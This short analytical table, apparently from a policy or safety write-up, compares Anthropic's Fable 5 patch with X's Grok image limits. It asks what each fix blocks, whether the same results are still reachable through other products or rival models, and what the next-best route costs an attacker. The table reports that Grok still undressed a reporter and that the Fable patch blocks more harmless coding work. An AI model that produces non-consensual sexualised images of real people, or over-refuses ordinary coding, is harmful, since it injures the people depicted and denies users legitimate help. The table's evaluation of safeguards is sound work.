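The table applies eight questions to Anthropic's June patch for Fable 5 and X's January limits on Grok. The questions about other products, other companies and cost matter most, because answering them identifies the attacker's next-best route.

| Question | Fable 5 patch | Grok limits |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the fix block? | The technique in Amazon's report | Revealing edits of real people by Grok's account on X |
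| How often do other requests to the same product still work? | No published figure | No overall rate, but Grok still undressed a male reporter in its chatbot interface on X |
| Can people get the same result from the provider's other products? | Yes, from Opus 4.8 for the reported examples | Yes, from the Grok app and website |
| Can they get it from other companies' models? | Yes, for the reported examples | Three rival chatbots declined |
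| How much more does the next-best route cost an attacker? | Probably little for the reported examples | Almost nothing |
| Who tested the fix? | Anthropic and CAISI | Journalists and a non-profit researcher |
| How much harmless use does it block? | More coding and debugging than before, with no figure | Unknown |
| When should someone test it again? | When Anthropic changes the safeguards or a new open-weight model appears | When xAI changes Grok's image tools or adds a new way to reach them |
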